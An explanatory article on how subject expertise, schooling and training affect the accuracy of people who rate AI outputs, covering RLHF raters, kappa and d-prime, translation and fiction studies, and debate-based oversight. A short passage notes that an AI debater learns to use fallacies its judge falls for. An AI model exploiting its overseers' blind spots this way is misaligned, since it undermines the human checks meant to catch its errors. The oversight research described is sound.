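# How expertise and education affect the reliability of people who judge AI outputs

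## Who judges AI outputs, and what makes a judgement reliable?

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. Some compare a chatbot's answers, and the company uses their preferences to train the next version. Others mark a system's test answers, or check the work of a system that may be better at the subject than they are. An *evaluator* is anyone whose judgement of an AI output is recorded and used. Researchers study how often evaluators are right, and whether subject knowledge or more years of schooling makes them right more often. This research also covers an older dispute in psychology about whether education makes people more or less prone to *motivated reasoning*, which is weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach.

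### The jobs

Most evaluators are *raters*, who score, label or compare outputs. Many work on *preference training*, which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a widely used account of the method, describes how OpenAI applied it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

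Contractors first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. For each prompt, they then scored four to nine outputs from 1 to 7 and ranked them, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts to give each output a number. The difference between two outputs' numbers represents the log-odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher numbers. No step after the ranking checks whether the preferred output is true. If raters tend to reward fluent mistakes, the reward model learns to give those mistakes high numbers, and the language model learns to make them.

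Labelling a benchmark is a narrower task. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, scores answers against written criteria. An AI grader does the routine scoring. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met given criteria in a separate set of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses that set, in which 186 physicians graded 29,511 cases, usually two to a case. Grading professional work is more open-ended. *GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, compares finished work by industry experts and AI models on quality, speed and cost. Such work usually has no answer key, since two competent lawyers can draft different contracts that are both good.

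An *oversight judge* decides whether an AI system is right on a question the judge could not settle alone. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks beyond their own ability. In *debate*, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judging is difficult in both cases partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

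### The people who do them

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to rate outputs for InstructGPT. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The highest qualification was a high-school degree for two of them, an undergraduate degree for ten and a master's for seven; none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Although these raters had more schooling than most adults, their knowledge of the subjects they rated is unknown, because the published survey covers the level of their degrees but not the field.

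OpenAI selected the people who judged its models' outputs largely for agreement with its researchers, not for subject knowledge. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech.

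OpenAI had also hired and trained its own raters for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), instead of using Amazon's Mechanical Turk. DeepMind used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit raters in Britain for *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on the chatbot Sparrow. For both, it required at least an undergraduate degree but did not specify a subject.

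Since then, the laboratories have begun to pay professionals, because some work can't be checked automatically. A model can practise coding against a test that shows whether the program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature on the trade, reports that AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for good work in their fields. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, profiles one of these professionals, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works on medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric they have written with others in their field, and the grades are used in further training. An analyst at PitchBook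 estimated the market for this service at $17 billion or more.

CBS News reported in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* that Mercor had a pool of more than 100,000 freelancers by October 2026. Among them, a physician had worked on interpreting laboratory results, and a music producer had compared two versions of a lyric. Only some of the pool works at any one time. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work each week, a figure 科技迷M repeats.

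These specialists are paid more than other raters. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, gives Mercor's advertised rates as $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, against an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. Mercor also compiled the average, from job sites, and it has an interest in making its experts look scarce and valuable. The rates reflect what laboratories believe they are buying, but none of this reporting measured whether the doctors judge more accurately than the trainers paid $31.

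### Schooling, subject knowledge, reasoning and practice

A physician hired by a laboratory to grade medical answers brings at least four distinct attributes to the job, which people tend to conflate when they call raters "qualified".

*General education* means years of schooling or highest degree, whatever the subject. DeepMind's entry rule required only this. *Domain expertise* is trained knowledge of the subject an output is about, so it depends on the question as much as on the person. A *lay rater* is a rater without domain expertise in the subject being judged. For example, a cardiologist is an expert on heart murmurs but a lay rater on tax law. Even someone with two master's degrees can be a lay rater for nearly everything a chatbot writes.

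Reasoning skill is harder to define. It includes noticing when a conclusion does not follow and withholding judgement when the evidence is thin. Psychologists use a short test to measure one part of it, *numeracy*, which is the ability to understand and use quantitative information. Schooling and reasoning skill are probably somewhat correlated, but a diploma only loosely predicts how well its holder will spot a bad argument in an unfamiliar field.

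Raters can also be trained in the rating task itself, so that they learn what the people in charge mean by their scale. The Sparrow raters worked through five to ten practice tasks and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each one. The researchers then used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contracted annotators who were new to the product separately scored the same five voice-agent sessions on eight dimensions. They then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and settle how to read the rubric before scoring the main pool of 209.

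Instructions can change a rater's verdict even when the rater's expertise and education stay the same. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater following each set of instructions correctly could rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

Specialists do not always get much of this preparation. 科技迷M describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who was offered work assessing chatbot conversations. Her onboarding call was set for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. These are two workers' accounts, and neither includes a measure of accuracy. Still,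 it seems plausible that a hurried specialist who is unsure of the rating scale rates worse than a lay rater who has practised using it.

Because the four qualities tend to occur together, most comparisons between groups of raters are hard to interpret. If physicians spot dangerous advice better than crowdworkers do, their medical knowledge could explain it, but so could their additional schooling or a more serious approach to the task. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, comes closer to isolating clinical experience, because it compares two groups of physicians who differ far more in experience than in general education. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents; the second had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Both groups graded the same answers, with 82,500 matched decisions from each. Agreement among the physicians was substantial but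 uneven, and the difficult answers were often plausible ones that left something out, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. When a resident and a senior doctor disagree about such an answer, the comparison cannot show who is right.

### Accuracy, agreement and sensitivity

*Accuracy* is how often a judgement matches an independently known correct answer. To measure it, an organiser hides *known-answer items*, which are test items with an established answer, among the ordinary ones. *Agreement* is how often evaluators match one another. It is cheaper to measure because it requires only a second evaluator, which partly explains why papers report it so often.

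Raw agreement flatters raters when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, whether or not they read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall rates of approval and rejection. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

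For a rater who is hunting for errors, the *hit rate* is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the rater flags by mistake. Flagging more freely tends to push up both, so neither means much alone. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, puts them together:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

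The function z gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a given proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A rater who flags the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones has a d′ of zero.

Raters can agree with each other more often and still catch fewer errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Two lay raters each flag 10 answers, 8 of them the same, so they agree on 96 of the 100, but each catches only 5 errors. Two experts each flag 20 answers, 10 of them the same, so they agree on only 80, but each catches 15 errors.

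| | Lay raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each one catches (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
| Right answers each one flags (of 80) | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement within the pair | 96% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.375 |
| Accuracy of each | 80% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| d′ | 0.86 | 2.21 |

The lay raters agree on 96 of the 100 answers, as both flag the same 8 and both leave the same 88 unflagged. Chance would give agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. The experts agree on 80 answers, 10 flagged and 70 unflagged. Chance would give agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375.

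The experts catch far more errors than the lay raters, even though the lay raters have much higher agreement and kappa. Each lay rater misses 15 of the 20 errors, and the two agree so well because they mostly miss the same ones. Each expert misses five, and the figures imply that these are different errors, so together the experts catch all 20. Choosing raters by kappa would therefore select the worse pair, because agreement does not measure accuracy.

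Accuracy can also mislead. A rater who flags nothing scores 80% here, level with the lay raters, because 80 of the answers are right. Accuracy also depends on how suspicious a rater is. If one of the experts became more suspicious, and the hit rate rose to 0.865 and the false-alarm rate to 0.135, the expert would be just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ would still be 2.21), but accuracy would fall from 90% to 86.5%. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra hits. Whether the extra hits are worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error does, and in medicine they may be.

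Agreement gives some information about accuracy. When two raters give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no item, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. But raters who agree on every item can still have any error rate, because they can make the same mistakes. The experts disagree on 20 of the 100 answers, so their average error rate must be at least 10%, and it is exactly that. The lay raters disagree on only 4, so theirs must be at least 2%, but it is actually 20%.

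The HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 77% of their verdicts were passes. If every case had exactly two graders, which is nearly true, chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, and kappa would be roughly 0.36. If each case also has one correct verdict, at least 11% of the grades are wrong. Both results are rough calculations from the published totals. Assuming one correct verdict per case is a large assumption, because disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about whether the model should have asked for more context, where two good doctors may differ.

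InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so the kappa is about 0.45 if ties are ignored. A separate group who had skipped the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the screening did not obviously make raters more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% for pairs of researchers on the earlier summarisation project. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons used in training, so mistakes in those labels could not be caught by comparing two raters' answers.

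Laboratories nonetheless often treat agreement as accuracy. OpenAI's screening test measured agreement with the researchers' own labels. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, DeepMind built a pool of "super raters" from people whose agreement was high enough, and took a majority vote of several raters on each example. *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for grading AI health advice automatically, treats alignment with clinicians as the "ultimate validation" and reports a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for a baseline method. Expert labels are a better standard than most, but if the panel shares a blind spot, an automated grader that copies it earns a higher kappa. *ClinConsensus* deals with lopsided labels by reporting Macro-F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two. This stops a grader from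 looking good by passing everything, although the verdicts are still compared with those of other physicians.

Sparrow's raters agreed poorly on the subtler rules of conduct, such as the one against microaggressions. The researchers thought that clearer instructions or more training might help. They may be right, but a moral question may have no independently known answer to train raters towards, in which case researchers can measure only how much raters agree.

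### The questions Irving and Askell asked

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving and Askell (2019) wrote while at OpenAI, lists many of the open problems about evaluators. They had debate in mind, and because language models could not yet argue in ordinary prose, they proposed experiments in which people played both debaters, one of them assigned to lie, and the judge.

The first question on Irving and Askell's list is whether a person picked at random, with no training, would judge well enough. Mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary opinion survey because an AI debater adapts to its judge. If a judge falls for a certain fallacy, the system learns to use it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it.

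They then asked whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. An organiser might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had longer to think, or known experts. They cautioned that domain expertise "may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate", which matters when hiring judges. The evidence they cited is mixed, since expertise seems to reduce bias but expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Ideally, a method for selecting good judges would work without known answers. Testing the method still requires them, so they advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

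Expertise often doesn't carry over from one subject to another, but the ability to evaluate arguments, which Irving and Askell insisted is distinct from knowledge, might. Whether skill at judging carries over is crucial for oversight because nobody can check the answers to the most important questions. For those, a supervisor will have to rely on judges who have proved reliable only on questions whose answers could be checked.

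The rest of the list concerns things an organiser can change. Practice, peer review or formal training in argument might improve judges. People may handle some kinds of question better than others, or the same question better in a different wording, such as one that uses frequencies instead of probabilities. Requiring debaters to stick to calm, factual statements might make judging easier, though it could also make it harder. Several judges might also do better than one. Here the paper cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote can be much more reliable than a single judge if each judge is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but is less reliable if each is slightly more likely to be wrong. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that voters err independently, which the two lay raters in the invented example do not.

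Irving and Askell ran a few informal debates among colleagues and warned readers not to treat the transcripts as data. In one debate, about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problem, are probably equal, the layperson who followed the whole exchange sided with the liar. This had little to do with expertise. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice, so this easy mistake was never corrected. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask for explanations throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

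## Do experts and lay raters reach different verdicts on the same output?

### Questions with a right answer

Domain expertise makes a large difference on hard questions that have a known answer. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists, who held or were working towards a doctorate in the same field, tried to answer the questions, as did skilled non-experts trained in a different field. The non-experts could search the web freely but could not ask an AI system, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts got 34% right, while guessing among the four options would get about 25% right.

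Both groups were highly educated, so schooling can't explain much of the gap. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that specialists could answer and non-experts could not. Participants also had to find the answers themselves. Someone judging an AI system's answer also sees the explanation that comes with it, which may help or mislead a non-expert.

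GPT-4 scored 39% in the original paper, but models have since outscored both groups. Developers now usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model did better on these than the specialists it had recruited, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At that level, a lay rater who approved every answer would catch no mistakes but would still be more accurate than a specialist working alone.

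### Machine translation

A sentence can have several good translations, so there is no single correct one to grade against. But translations can contain mistakes that anyone fluent in both languages can confirm, and researchers have spent years comparing how well different kinds of raters find them. Much of this work draws on WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a competition between translation systems and collects human ratings of the results.

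In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate leading entries from the 2020 competition, along with human translations. The professionals could read the whole document, and they labelled the errors in each sentence by type and severity using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error usually added five points to the score, a minor error one point, and a minor punctuation error a tenth of a point, so lower scores are better.

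The new ratings overturned much of WMT's ranking. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The professionals ranked the two human translations highest, with average penalties of 3.43 and 3.62 points, against 5.03 for the best machine translation. But WMT's crowd workers had compared each output with an English reference translation rather than the Chinese original, so the different rankings may reflect the rating method as well as the raters' expertise.

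Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale, from 0 to 6, and both could see the surrounding text. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |

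The two groups gave the best human translation nearly the same score, but the crowd workers scored every machine more than a point higher than the professionals did. The crowd workers gave almost everything about 5, as one would expect from people who miss most errors or don't read closely enough to find them. Generosity alone would have raised every score, including the best human translation's. The crowd workers also scored the human paraphrase, a deliberately free translation, below the best machine. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers' ten average scores were all within 0.28 points of one another, and a machine had the highest.

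Two separate groups of professionals, one using the 0-to-6 scale and the other marking errors, ranked the systems in mostly the same order, which supports treating their verdicts as the standard. Most automatic metrics, which score a translation by computer, also matched the error-based ranking better than WMT's human ratings did.

Expertise mattered again when researchers re-examined a well-known claim by Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hassan and colleagues based this claim on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three non-experts to rank the human translation against Microsoft's and Google's machine translations. The non-experts were not typical lay raters, since all three were language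 technology researchers and native Chinese speakers with advanced English.

On texts originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation first. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with a method called TrueSkill. The human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the non-experts, and only the lead among professionals was statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130, though both figures are low. Microsoft's test sentences, like its choice of raters, weakened the parity claim. Half of them were originally written in English and then translated into Chinese, and on sentences like these Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the human translation and Microsoft's.

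Non-experts may be more forgiving. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which Castilho and colleagues compared crowd workers with professionals across 11 languages. The crowd workers gave machine output higher marks for both fluency and meaning, and they corrected very little of it. Castilho and colleagues' explanation was that people without translation training miss subtle differences and tend to accept a sentence as it is when it is hard to fix.

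Professionals miss errors too if they see too little of the text. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators whether a machine or a human translation better kept the meaning of a Chinese text. When the translators saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, but the difference was not significant. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%. An article about a festival in Hong Kong helps explain the change. The machine translation called it the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Either name could pass on its own, but even a reader who knows no Chinese would suspect a mistake after seeing both.

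Experts and non-experts do not always differ. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested three claims from the 2019 competition, this time with non-translators with an advanced command of the source language. For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, by 42% to 34% among translators and 46% to 36% among non-translators. For English to German, neither group had a significant preference. They split only on German to English, where two translators preferred one of the human versions to the machine's, while the single non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%. One person can't represent non-translators in general, but the other two results suggest that some crowd workers do badly because they lack fluency or care, and that training in translation matters less than the earlier studies implied.

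WMT has since given professional translators priority over crowd workers, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). The choice of rater still makes a large difference. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues compared WMT's ratings with those of two groups of their own, using English-to-Russian translations by one human and seven leading systems from the 2024 competition. The first group, their in-house evaluators, were native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a relevant degree or translation experience. The second was 13 professional translators.

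| Per segment of text | WMT annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

The in-house evaluators followed almost the same procedure as WMT's annotators and marked five times as many errors. They marked nearly as many major errors as the professionals, who mainly found more minor ones. A careful bilingual rater without professional training may therefore find most of the serious mistakes in a translation, in which case training would mainly help with minor ones.

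This result is tentative because the two groups used different severity scales, and equal counts don't prove that they marked the same errors. Some of the professionals' extra marks could also be false alarms, since there is no independent answer key to check them against. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had its own system in the ranking, though it finished in the middle.

Raters with more expertise also spent more time, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a project that gave the same training materials to 35 professional translators and 82 assessors who needed no background in translation. The professionals still spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, compared with 5 for the assessors. Part of expertise may be knowing to recheck a sentence even when it reads fluently.

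Fluency in a language does not guarantee that raters will use a scale in the same way. For *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people scored 50 machine translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguist and a native-speaking researcher agreed with a kappa of about 0.67, but the linguist and an untrained native speaker reached only 0.13 for meaning and 0.11 for fluency. The researchers attribute this to different readings of the scale. With one untrained rater and no answer key, though, the untrained speaker may also have been the better judge of what sounds natural. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement among other annotators also drops sharply when they mark detailed errors or work in languages with little data.

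Serious mistranslations have become less decisive since 2021, when they accounted for most of the machines' major errors. Popov and colleagues think the best systems may now preserve meaning better than human translators, while still producing less natural text. Their professionals narrowly gave the human translation the highest overall score, and their in-house evaluators placed it third. If errors of meaning keep getting rarer, more of these verdicts will depend on style.

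### Literary writing

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers of fiction to judge style. The readers compared published English translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with AI translations, reading about 30 pages of each. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%), which is not a significant majority. A day later they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words, and chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which is significant. Because the two shares are close, the significance of the second result may be due more to the larger number of comparisons than to closer reading. The readers could not reliably identify the AI version, and they tended to prefer the one they believed was human. The AI versions scored higher on every automatic metric. On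 this task, readers without training in translation leaned the same way as the professionals in the older studies.

Experts and lay readers disagreed much more sharply about imitations of famous authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing their source. They judged which passage was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style. The paper calls the writers "MFA-trained", but most were still studying for their Master of Fine Arts degree. The writers never judged their own work.

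The researchers generated two kinds of AI passages. For the first, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, including 20 samples of the author's prose. For the second, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Each one is the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one, so a value above 1 favours the AI. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the AI passage with probability p, they pick the human one with probability 1 − p, and

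odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, not 89%. The table gives the odds ratios with the matching shares in brackets. Chakrabarty and colleagues published the shares for the fine-tuned model, and the rest are calculated with the formula.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
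|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models had only instructions, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin. Any bias the MFA-trained readers had towards their peers' work, or towards the style their programmes teach, cannot have been very strong, because they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing. The models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact shares. But the reversal shows that the gap between expert and lay verdicts depends on the text as well as the reader.

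The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Their kappa for quality was 0.41 on the first kind of passage and 0.67 on the second, and for style it was 0.58 and 0.54. Among general readers, kappa was at most 0.26, and it was only 0.08 for quality on the first kind of passage. General readers differed widely over individual pairs, but they had real preferences on average. They chose the fine-tuned AI 70% to 80% of the time, whereas careless clicking, which can also produce a kappa as low as 0.08, would have split the votes evenly.

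*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up study, examined the reasons readers gave. It used the same 28 expert writers, a smaller group of 131 lay judges, and a majority vote on each pair. When the AI was given only instructions, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 44% for the lay judges. After fine-tuning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The larger study's 516 readers still differed from the experts after fine-tuning, so the follow-up's sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

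Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, the imagery and the syntax. They often objected when a writer explained too much. In one pair of passages, an expert and a lay judge both noticed that one had an unusual voice. The expert admired the voice and the internet slang. The lay judge found the passage hard to grasp, had to reread it, and chose the plainer one.

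Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, inferred readers' priorities statistically. They pooled five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, reading difficulty and variety of topics. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and recorded which features mattered most to the prediction. They then sorted readers with similar results into groups, without using information about who was an expert, and found two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to range of topics, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotional tone.

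This fits the written explanations well, but lay readers and critics did not judge the same stories in any of the five datasets. Business students preferred the AI in about 58% of comparisons between film synopses by a small language model and synopses by average human writers. Critics preferred the AI in about 2% of comparisons between AI stories and fiction from *The New Yorker*. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the stories. The experiments by Chakrabarty and his co-authors do not have this problem, because both groups read the same pairs.

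### Missing knowledge, missed errors and different tastes

A lay rater can disagree with an expert for several reasons, and not every disagreement is a mistake. The non-experts who took the GPQA test lacked knowledge, and could not work out the chemistry even though they tried hard and could search the whole web. A rater who approves the "Python Cultural Festival" after seeing the festival's other name a sentence earlier knows enough to be suspicious but has missed the problem. The lay judge who chose the plainer passage noticed the same things as the expert but had different taste.

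Raters who lack knowledge or miss errors give less accurate verdicts, because the questions they are judging have answers that don't depend on opinion. A chemical reaction has one product whatever anyone believes, and the Chinese article names one festival. Whether an idiosyncratic voice is better than a clear one has no such answer, so counting every departure from the experts' choice as a lay error would only measure agreement with experts. The experts' taste may be better informed, and they can defend it at greater length. That might be a good reason to follow it, but it doesn't make the lay preference false.

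One way to separate the three causes of disagreement is to show lay raters what the expert saw and ask them again. People who overlooked an error usually change their verdict as soon as someone points it out. People who lack the knowledge need an explanation and may have to take part of it on trust. If lay raters and experts differ in taste, a lay rater can agree that a phrase is a cliché and still enjoy it.

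Some disagreements are hard to classify without such a test. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through software that detects AI writing. When the AI had been given only instructions, the MFA-trained readers tended to reject the passages that the software flagged, and cliché density explained about 16% of this tendency. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the software detected. They may have missed the clichés, or they may have noticed them and not minded.

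Chakrabarty and Dhillon came close to running this test, though on the experts. They interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were by AI. One writer worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over something newer. Experts, too, can depart from the standards they say they hold. But the writers had just learned that AI wrote the passages they liked, and that alone could have changed their opinions.

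The wording of the question can turn a matter of taste into a matter of fact. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". That is a fair expression of taste if judges are asked which passage is better written. But Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so a judge asked which passage is closer to his style would be wrong to count them against the imitation. Even for style, the experiments had no items with a known correct answer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon could have created some by using the author's own passage as one of the two being compared, but they decided against it because readers might have recognised the passage or found it online.

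There is a good case for relying on lay readers in questions of taste when they are the intended audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues make this case for books. When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original, and general readers resemble the book-buying public more closely than MFA students do. A general reader's preference is direct evidence of what people will buy, while an expert's is at best a forecast of other people's taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues also point to a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 participants, in which 54% preferred the AI passages.

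Even so, people paid to compare short anonymous passages differ somewhat from customers choosing a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that readers might choose differently if they knew which text came from an AI system. The readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study, who spent hours with each book, leaned towards the human translator. That study involved translation and newer models, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how much an audience's verdict can depend on which readers researchers ask and what they give them to read. Low agreement adds a practical difficulty. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 19 to 21 general readers for each pair and only three experts, and an average over readers who disagree this much may describe few of them well.

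Following popular taste may also make models' writing less original. Marco and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences lowered a measure of models' linguistic originality by about 30%. Lay raters may not have caused the drop, since preference training changes many things at once. But if most raters reward prose that is easy to follow, a model trained on their choices will probably produce more of it, even for readers who want something stranger.

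An audience can also reliably judge only part of what makes an output good. Readers of a translated novel can say whether the English is enjoyable, but unless they know the original, they can't tell whether the translator left out a paragraph or reversed the meaning of a sentence. Similarly, a patient is the best judge of whether a chatbot's explanation of a prescription is clear, but someone with medical training has to check the dose.

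## How often are experts wrong in their own field?

Experts can make mistakes in their own field, as when someone with medical training gets a dose wrong. Specialists who took the GPQA test got about a third of the questions in their field wrong. However, they were answering questions rather than judging AI outputs. To measure how well experts judge AI outputs, researchers need outputs whose mistakes they already know.

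### Checking research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check "deep research" reports, for which an AI system searches the web and writes a long, cited answer to a research question. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across several papers.

The specialists were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their area and had reviewed others' work in it. They each wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well, and three AI systems wrote reports in response. Each specialist then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. They knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden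 test.

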